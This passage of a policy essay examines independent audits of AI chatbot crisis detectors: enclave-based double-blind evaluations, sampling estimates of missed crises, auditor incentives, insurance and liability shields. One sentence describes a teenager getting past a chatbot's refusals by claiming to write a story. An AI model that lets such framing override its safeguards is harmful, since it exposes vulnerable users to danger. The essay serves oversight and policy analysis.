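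The trade-secret argument is much weaker for a crisis trigger. A rival could do little with the news that 60% of a company's interventions are needless. Publishing the exact threshold might help someone planning violence avoid detection, but an auditor can publish the error rates without it. For truly sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest methods that companies already use in mergers. A small team reads the material on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and different auditors see different parts. The board and, in some cases, regulators get the full report, and the public gets a redacted one.

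Users' privacy deserves more weight than either, because users haven't agreed to the audit. People tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else, and removing their names won't always hide who they are. The auditor could ask for consent, but people in crisis may be less likely to reply, which would bias the sample, and the request would reveal that the company had flagged them. It is probably better to sample without consent but have clinicians bound by confidentiality read the conversations on site, copy nothing and report only totals. Privacy law may still forbid this in some places, so the auditor should settle the legal basis before asking for the logs. A regulator could supply that basis by ordering the audit.

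### The double-blind pilot

In August 2026 AVERI, a non-profit headed by Miles Brundage, tested one of Google's models with questions that Google couldn't see, while AVERI couldn't see the model's weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare AI evaluation to an exam, where a perfect score means little if the student has already seen the questions. An outside tester who uses a company's API reveals the questions to the company and has to trust it not to train on them. To run the model without the API, the tester would need the weights, which are among the company's most valuable secrets.

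The pilot ran inside a secure enclave. This is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the firm that owns the machine can't read it. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the two sides. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out the procedure:

1. The developer gathers its model weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and the code for the test.
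2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. This gives that side the power to switch the enclave off, but no other advantage.
3. Each side asks the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, and checks that the software is what both had agreed on.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side can first share a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise with.
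5. Each side uploads its real code and secret material. It may black out the parts of the code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they had chosen.

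The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small and cheap. The questions came from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered self-harm, weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own questions. Google saw neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers in their test, then gave Google a confidential report. The public learned that the method works, but nobody published the model's safety score.

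Trask and colleagues describe what AVERI couldn't verify. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source code would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or hold it to the approved list. Outsiders can't confirm that the enclave's operating system matches its source code by rebuilding it, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and checked the software fingerprint.

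That last point is awkward because Google was both the cloud provider and the company under test. An enclave normally protects a customer from the cloud provider, as long as the provider and the chip's manufacturer don't collude. Here, AVERI had to trust Google for part of a system meant to make such trust unnecessary. AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. The test was still an advance on the 2024 trial, in which Anthropic and the UK's AI institute used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

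The encryption slows computing by less than 5%. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review, so future runs should take less work if companies and auditors agree on standard contracts.

A double-blind test of a crisis trigger would stop a company from training its chatbot on the auditor's staged crises. It wouldn't show whether ordinary users get the same model, filters and router, or the reason for the threshold. The same technique could also help protect users' privacy. The company's logs and the auditor's grading program could go into an enclave, and only totals would come out. Trask and colleagues mention a precedent in medicine, where MLCommons' MedPerf platform tests AI on patient data that never leaves the institution holding it.

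A person would still have to read some conversations to check the grading program. Keeman and Keeman found that AI judges are better at spotting a crisis than at rating the answer, so a sensible auditor would use the program for counting and have clinicians review a much smaller sample.

### A worked audit of a crisis detector

Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations a week, and its detector flags 50,000 of them as possible crises and intervenes in each. An auditor picks a past week and has clinicians read 5,000 conversations from three random samples. (All the figures are invented.)

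| Conversations | Total in the week | Sample | Finding | Estimate for the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50,000 | 1,000 | 600 show no crisis | About 30,000 needless interventions |
| All unflagged | 9,950,000 | 3,000 | No missed crisis | Anywhere from none to nearly 10,000 missed |
| Higher-risk unflagged | 20,000 | 1,000 | 30 missed crises | About 600 missed in this group |

The flagged sample is the easiest to interpret. If 60% of it shows no crisis, then about 30,000 of the 50,000 interventions were needless, with a range of roughly 28,500 to 31,500 from sampling error. In the other 20,000 or so, the detector caught a real crisis.

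The large unflagged sample is easy to misread. Finding no missed crisis in 3,000 conversations doesn't mean there were none in 9.95 million. If a share $p$ of the unflagged conversations were missed crises, the chance of finding none in the sample would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. The highest $p$ that keeps this chance at 5% or more is the upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

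A rate of 0.1% applied to 9.95 million is nearly 10,000 missed crises a week. To bring the bound below 1,000, the auditor would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no missed crises, which would intrude on ten times as many people.

The auditor therefore looks where missed crises are likely. This higher-risk group might contain conversations that scored just below the threshold, or whose users mentioned suicide elsewhere that week. The sample contains 30 missed crises, a rate of 3%, which implies about 600 among the group's 20,000 conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 420 to 850. There may be more outside the group. The detector caught 97% of all crises if there were none, but only two thirds if it missed close to 10,000 in total.

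Without an audit, the company could truthfully announce that its detector judged more than 99.5% of conversations correctly, that it had intervened in 50,000 possible crises in a week, and that a random check of 3,000 other conversations had found no missed crisis. Readers would not know that most of the interventions were needless or that the detector had missed hundreds of people in crisis. The accuracy figure is especially uninformative because real crises are so rare that a detector that never flagged anything would score slightly higher.

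Whether 30,000 needless interventions are too many depends on how much worse users think a missed crisis is. If they think it is 50 times as bad as a needless intervention, as in the earlier threshold example, they would want the company to intervene whenever the chance of a crisis is above about 2%. In the higher-risk group, it is 3%. Intervening in all 20,000 of those conversations would catch 600 more crises and add 19,400 needless interventions. Counting each needless intervention as one unit of harm, those users would see 30,000 units avoided and 19,400 added, so they would want the detector to flag more. If they thought a missed crisis was only 20 times as bad, they would leave the threshold alone. The auditor can't tell from the counts which ratio is right, so the panel has to set its ratio first.

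The estimates also depend on the clinicians who read the conversations. If a clinician mistakenly sees a crisis in 1% of harmless conversations, about 10 of the 30 missed crises could be false. Two clinicians should read each conversation independently, with the chatbot's intervention hidden so that they can't tell which conversations the detector flagged, and the auditor should publish how often they agreed. The auditor should also confirm that the company's list of conversations is complete, perhaps by comparing it with billing or computing records. If the company deletes some chats immediately, the sample will miss them.

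### When the product changes after the audit

By the time the auditor reports, the company may have replaced the detector. Outside testers are already struggling to keep up with the pace of development and rapidly rising computing costs, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). For example, Google changed its model partway through the Canadian tests.

The objection that audit findings go out of date is stronger for some findings than for others. An error rate measured in October may be wrong by December, but a finding that lawyers can overrule clinicians without giving a reason will probably hold until somebody changes the rules. An old error rate still shows how the company treated people when it was measured, which matters to a regulator or a court even if the software has since changed.

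Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year. A new release, a training run or a serious incident would prompt its own review. Automated monitoring would cover things that can change any day, such as filter settings and the model's API responses. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse or be reviewed again if those conditions changed so that it no longer applied.

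In the worked example, the auditor might state that the estimates hold for the current detector and threshold as long as the detector flags between 0.4% and 0.6% of conversations. If the company quietly raised the threshold and weekly flags fell from 50,000 to 35,000, or 0.35% of conversations, the monitor would alert the auditor.

But counting flags isn't enough to tell whether the detector is getting worse. Teenagers may adopt new slang for suicide that it doesn't recognise, while a popular new drama sets off more false alarms. The total would then stay near 50,000 even as the detector got worse. To notice, clinicians would have to keep reading unflagged conversations. If they read 200 higher-risk ones a week, they would expect to find about 6 missed crises, or 12 if the rate doubled. Even if the rate hadn't changed, they would find 12 or more by chance in about one week a year. Over four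 weeks, they would expect 24, or 48 if the rate doubled, and chance alone is very unlikely to produce 48. The drawback is that clinicians would read more than 10,000 extra private conversations a year.

Continuous monitoring also requires deciding how big a change in an AI system should trigger a new review. Financial auditors have thresholds for which errors are large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed equivalent for AI. A threshold set too low would overwhelm auditors with alerts about trivial updates, while one set too high would let a company avoid review by making many small changes. Extensive monitoring is part of AAL-3, which they judged infeasible in January, though an AAL-2 audit includes some monitoring.

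A company can start on the simplest part before AAL-3. It could send its auditor every change to the crisis threshold on the day it takes effect, with the reason and the name of the person who approved it.

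## Choosing and paying the auditor, and acting on the findings

An auditor who learns of every change to a crisis trigger can still downplay the changes. If the developer picks the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, the auditor also stands to gain from its own evaluation. AI Frontiers makes this criticism of most proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), including the FRONTIER Act's.

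An auditor who cared only about money would write a lenient report whenever

$$k \times F > q \times V$$

Here $k$ is the chance that a harsh report loses the client, $F$ is the future fees from that client, $q$ is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report, and $V$ is what the auditor would then lose. Suppose, for illustration, that a harsh report has a 40% chance of costing the auditor $5 million in future fees, and that exposure of a lenient one would cost it $20 million in other business. The auditor then expects to make more money by being lenient if the chance of exposure is below 10%.

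Most auditors care about more than money, but financial pressure can affect their work without anyone lying. An auditor may accept an explanation that deserved another question, or describe a serious fault as a minor one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

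AI auditors are especially exposed to developers' influence because they have so few possible clients. Many are small organisations that can easily come to depend on one developer's money, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) adds that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and opinions about which risks matter. Anthropic has partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to spin out an evaluation business, which would be tied to a developer from the start.

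### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that a different arrangement can change auditors' behaviour comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report.

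Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000 to carry out. So some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly chose about half and changed four things for them:

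- Researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

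Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit, and many of these false readings were just under it, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest firms.

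Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserved those for extreme violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, since every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each would be weak alone. If plants chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still get work despite the re-checks. Random assignment would fail if the fee didn't cover the measurements, and a higher fee without re-checks would still allow bribes. In the formula above, assignment lowers $k$ and re-checking raises $q$.

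Part of this design would transfer easily to an audit of a crisis trigger. A second group of clinicians could re-read 20% of the sampled conversations without knowing what the first group had decided. A finding that lawyers had too much influence over the threshold would be harder to re-check, because two competent auditors might honestly disagree. Linking pay to agreement could then reward auditors for reaching the conventional conclusion. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and random assignment would be much less useful if only three or four organisations could do the work.

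### Facebook's privacy assessments and New York's hiring audits

In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Facebook to obtain an independent assessment of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as assessor, with the FTC's approval, and paid it. PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance. But in December 2015, during the period the report covered, Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed data about its users to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The full scale of the leak, up to 87 million people, became public only in 2018.

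PwC had based its assessment on statements by Facebook's management about the company's controls. An assessor can check such statements competently and still miss how the data leaked. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, and the FTC's new order required assessors to gather and test evidence themselves instead of relying mainly on management's statements. A regulator that lets the company choose its auditor, subject to approval, therefore also needs to control how the auditor works.

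New York City's law on automated hiring tools, in force since July 2023, failed partly because the city did not check the audits properly. Employers who use one of these tools must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how it treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, for example, the auditor reports an "impact ratio" of 0.6 for women. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require them to change a tool with a low one.

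DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the latest official review, a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. The city's consumer protection department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The state auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of which never reached the department. The department's reviewers hadn't consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

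The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore avoid an audit by claiming that its recruiters make the decisions, which an outsider will struggle to disprove.

### Seven remedies compared

| Remedy | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties | Some paperwork and embarrassment | The auditor still gains from a good result |
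| Cooling-off periods | Fewer qualified auditors | Old friendships and hope of the next contract |
| AEF-1 evaluation standard | Longer contract negotiations | Developers can hire someone who ignores it |
| Assignment by a regulator, paid from a common fund | A levy and an office to run it | Pressure on the office; a small pool of auditors |
| Overseer of auditors | Inspectors and investigations | Companies may still choose and pay |
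| Government evaluators | Perhaps hundreds of expert staff | Political pressure; state access to private chats |
| Mandatory insurance | Premiums and a great deal of capital | Harms that nobody sues over; losses too large to cover |

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and a sensible minimum. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest. A useful disclosure would state what share of the auditor's income comes from the developer, and list the shareholdings and previous employers of the auditor's staff. Readers can then give the report less weight, but they can't know how much less.

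A cooling-off period stops people from auditing a company they recently worked for, or from joining one they recently audited. A two-year period would protect auditors' independence but make them less competent, because much of an engineer's inside knowledge would be out of date by the end of it. Rotating auditors also protects independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation because evaluators who keep returning to the same company can grow too familiar with it. But Gujarat already limited auditors to three years at a plant, and the false reports continued, presumably because the next auditor also wanted to be hired.

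Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* announced a network of independent evaluators, also called the AI Evaluator Forum, and a new standard for their work, AEF-1. The standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluation's independence, access and transparency. A small evaluator can cite it when a developer demands a veto over publication, and the developer will find it harder to insist if every respectable competitor also refuses. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and it is another standard written by the people it applies to.

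Having a regulator assign the auditor comes closest to what worked in Gujarat. Kalkar and colleagues want the auditor to be paid from a fund instead of directly by the company under evaluation. If developers paid a levy of 0.05% of revenue, a company with $20 billion in revenue would contribute $10 million a year. That would pay for several audits at the moderate level of assurance, which Brundage and colleagues price at $1 million or more. The levy should depend on revenue instead of the number of audits, so that a company can't save money by being audited less. But whoever runs the fund would be powerful, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over who is appointed.

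In 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides which firms may audit listed companies, and investigates and fines those firms. Three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no country that had fundamentally reformed auditors' incentives.

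California has begun to build something similar for AI. Assembly Bill 1405 requires the state to set up a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing audits needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The public will be able to see who is allowed to audit, but the registry's value will depend on whether anyone re-examines the audits. New York City did very little of this.

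Governments can also carry out audits themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American, and divided each audit into three steps: designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence. In aviation, public officials are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials judge only the auditors. Governments tend to be more involved when outsiders could suffer severe harm, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and the company's claims are expensive to check.

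Stein and colleagues therefore want public bodies to be directly involved in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's internals. They would leave most audits of governance and security to private firms under public oversight. They matched types of auditor to conditions but didn't measure which regimes prevented harm, so their advice rests partly on the assumption that established industries have roughly the right arrangement.

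Their criteria don't clearly favour a private or a public auditor for a crisis trigger. Investigating how staff set the threshold is a governance audit, which a private firm could do. The flagged conversations are extremely sensitive, which favours a public body, but many users would rather have almost anyone read them than the government. A regulator could appoint independent clinicians to read the conversations and never receive them itself.

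### Making an insurer bear the loss

AI Frontiers would rather require developers to buy liability insurance. An auditor that passes a dangerous system may lose some reputation, but an insurer that covers one has to pay the claims, so the insurer has a reason to inspect carefully and charge careless companies more.

Ramakrishnan's example of a developer worth $5 billion that could cause $200 billion of damage shows the appeal of compulsory insurance. The developer bought the cheapest safety regime because it could never lose more than it owned. Suppose the law now requires it to insure against the full $200 billion, and the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected damage.

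| Safety regime | Price | Annual risk | Premium | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million |

The company now prefers the comprehensive regime, as society does, but only if the insurer can tell which regime the company has. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, it creates what economists call moral hazard. The company saves $190 million by choosing the basic regime again, and the insurance removes whatever fear of a lawsuit the company still had.

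Insurers currently can't tell which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Mandatory insurance would therefore still need something like an audit, though the insurer would choose the auditor and want to hear bad news.

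*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives examples of insurers that have enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules, and of others that have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company that didn't fund the paper, concludes that insurance has the most potential to reduce harm from catastrophes and much less for small risks and product accidents, where market forces already support liability. He favours a narrow mandate to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer, which its customers own. Members of a mutual would have reason to watch one another, since each would help to pay for the others' disasters. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary.

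Rare losses are hard to price, even for an honest insurer with full access. Suppose a developer's annual chance of causing $50 billion of damage is either 0.1% or 1%. The fair annual premium is $50 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. If an insurer covers five such developers for ten years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is 95% at the lower risk and 61% at the higher one. An insurer that initially thought the two risks equally likely would, after ten years without a catastrophe, think the lower one only about 61% likely. By then, a competitor that assumed the lower risk would have charged less and taken its customers.

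Some insurers would rather not sell this cover. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer and can lose their stake if a defined catastrophe happens. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government scheme that charges developers according to their risk, but he accepts that a government couldn't pay for an existential disaster either.

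Insurance also depends on liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies bear the costs they cause. If victims can't successfully sue a company, its insurer has no claims to pay and therefore no reason to inspect it.

Insurance would do little to make a crisis-referral trigger fair to users. An insurer pays out for missed crises but not for needless referrals, so it would push for frequent referrals, just as a lawyer concerned only with liability would.

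### After a bad finding

Gujarat's auditors could reduce pollution because the regulator could act on their findings by fining a plant, closing it, or having its water and electricity cut off. Under the old system, officials hardly used the audits because they didn't trust them. Industry also sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on the reports. An audit is of little use unless its report is reliable and the regulator reads it.

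The first step after an audit should be to publish the results. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the body that oversees auditors, and letting a regulator or court see it when the company has to correct something. The public would get a structured statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limits. For a crisis trigger, that statement should estimate how many crises the trigger missed and how many interventions were needless.

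The company would then have a set time to correct the fault or dispute the finding. Kalkar and colleagues want a second group of experts to examine disputes over substance, and a protected reserve in the common fund to pay for it. The original auditor would re-test any correction and check whether it had caused new problems. This matters for a crisis trigger because a company can easily reduce missed crises by interrupting many more people who are in no danger.

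The deadline for fixing a fault should depend on what the fix involves. A company can train a detector to recognise a common phrase for suicide within days, but it may need a couple of months to change who approves the detector's threshold. If the company misses the deadline, the unresolved finding should go to the regulator and stay on the public record.

Some findings require immediate action. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) notes that drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trial results justify approval, and argues that AI companies shouldn't have it either. Blocking a release is a good remedy for a model that nobody uses yet, but if millions of people already use a chatbot, blocking its next release may keep a better version from them. For a chatbot already in use, the regulator needs the power to order a change or a return to an earlier setting.

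The auditor should probably not have the power to stop a launch. An auditor whose report automatically stopped a launch would face heavy pressure to soften the report, and would be judging whether the benefits of a release outweigh its risks, which is a public decision. A better rule would require the regulator to decide whether to stop the launch by a fixed date after a serious finding, and to publish its reasons.

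If an audit estimates that a chatbot missed 600 crises in one week, improving the detector protects future users but doesn't help people who have already been harmed. The company could contact the people whose conversations the auditor identified and explain how to complain. A message about an old crisis might distress them, so clinicians should help decide how and when to send it.

Users who sue may also need the law's help. According to Haykel's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025), a claimant who was even 1% at fault can be denied any damages in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia. He suggests that courts should presume a developer liable, unless it can prove otherwise, when a claimant shows that its AI agent departed from published reliability methods or industry best practice. A bad audit finding could trigger the same presumption for a chatbot.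 Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, which would pay victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. A no-fault fund would do little to encourage care unless developers that caused more harm paid more into it.

### Liability shields in California and Connecticut

Some legislators have considered using audits to limit lawsuits instead. The 2025 version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer sued over personal injury or property damage could have defeated an otherwise valid claim by proving that it held the certificate (an affirmative defence).

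The bill stalled that year. Its backer Fathom, an AI safety non-profit, planned to try again with a different form of legal protection, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Axios gives children's safety as an example of an area where a company might seek certification, so such protection could cover the ordinary harms that most audit laws leave out.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a rewritten SB 813 on 9 September 2026. It sets criteria for a state agency to designate independent verification organizations, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described as "super-auditors" able to assess whether a system exceeds minimum legal requirements. No developer has to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues include help in court among the main provisions of Connecticut's scheme, but not of California's. OpenAI supported the final bill, while the Business Software Alliance,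 a trade association, feared that California would create a separate regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Connecticut passed its law in May 2026. Under a multi-year pilot, the state's consumer protection department can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in a civil case. According to AI Frontiers, this helps companies in court without entirely shielding them.

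In a Connecticut case like the Raines', a developer might therefore present its certificate as evidence of reasonable care. The family could reply that the IVO had examined a different version, or had never looked at long conversations with teenagers. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, uses and conditions that the IVO assessed. Without that limit, a company could use a certificate for a cautious model to defend a reckless one it released later.

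### Whether a shield would protect users or the company

Without legal protection, companies may avoid voluntary audits because claimants could use the findings against them. Protection might also make companies more candid with the auditor. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that joined and met the standard would be protected from tort liability when customers misused their models. Ball wants several such bodies to compete, because nobody yet knows which way of governing AI works best.

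Haykel raises several objections. Certifiers need customers, so they may compete by being lenient. Under the 2025 bill, the attorney general could revoke a lax certifier's licence but might lack the expertise to tell which certifiers are lax. New capabilities can make a safeguard obsolete within weeks, before the certificate expires. And because certification was voluntary, the most careless developers could choose not to be certified.

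Ball's limit to misuse by customers is also hard to apply. If a teenager gets past a chatbot's refusals by saying he is writing a story, the company may call that misuse, while his parents may call it a foreseeable failure of the safeguard.

How much protection the shield gives can decide which auditor a company wants. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million a year in damages for the harm its chatbot causes. An audit costs it $20 million in fees, staff time and legal risk. A strict auditor would also make it spend $35 million on repairs that halve the harm, while a lax one would require nothing. (These figures are invented, and they assume that courts fully compensate victims unless a shield applies.)

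| Share of damages the shield removes | Cost with no audit | Cost with a strict audit | Cost with a lax audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $105 million | $120 million |
| One fifth | $100 million | $95 million | $100 million |
| Four fifths | $100 million | $65 million | $40 million |

Without a liability shield, the company avoids audits. With a weak shield, it hires the strict auditor, because it still pays most of the damages and so gains by preventing harm. Harm to victims falls from $100 million to $50 million, of which $10 million goes uncompensated. With a strong shield, the company does best financially by hiring the lax auditor. The harm then stays at $100 million and $80 million of it goes uncompensated, so the audit protects the company against its users.

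Both sides of the argument can therefore be right, depending on how strong the shield is and who picks the auditor. If a regulator assigned the strict auditor, the harm would be halved even under the strong shield, though victims would still bear $40 million. If the repairs cost $50 million, the weak shield would no longer give the company enough reason to hire the strict auditor.

A legislator who wants to try a liability shield could start with something like Connecticut's limited help in court and add conditions. The protection should cover only the harm and the version of the system that the auditor examined, end if the company misled the auditor, and apply only if someone other than the company chose the auditor. Legislators should also be wary of combining a strong shield with mandatory insurance, because insurers have less reason to inspect when they expect to pay out less.

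### A checklist for judging an audit

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) treats independence as depending on the arrangements around an evaluation as well as on the evaluator. Anyone assessing an audit should therefore ask about the contract, how the auditor was paid and how the findings will be followed up before reading the conclusion.

| Question | The audit adds information if | It may add only reassurance if |
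|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the auditor gets more work? | A regulator or an independent fund decides | The developer decides |
| Who chose the harms and the criteria? | The auditor, a public body or a panel that included users | The developer chose them, or the auditor checked only the company's own policy |
| Where did the evidence come from? | The auditor drew the samples and interviewed staff alone | Managers supplied statements and selected documents |
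| Has anyone re-checked the work? | A second team repeated a random part of it | Nobody has, or an official only confirmed that a report exists |
| Has this auditor ever failed a client? | Yes, and it kept its licence and its income | Never, or its contracts ended soon afterwards |
| What does the report leave out? | It names the version, the gaps and any refusal of access | It gives a general verdict on the company or brand |
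| Does it count both kinds of error? | It estimates missed crises and needless interventions | It counts referrals, or gives one figure for accuracy |
| Who can publish a bad finding? | The auditor can, without the developer's consent | The developer can delay, edit or bury it |
| What happened after the last bad finding? | The company corrected the fault by a deadline, and someone re-tested it | The company promised to consider the recommendations |
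| What does a pass cost users? | Nothing, or a narrow limit on claims about what the auditor examined | They lose the right to sue over harms that nobody examined |
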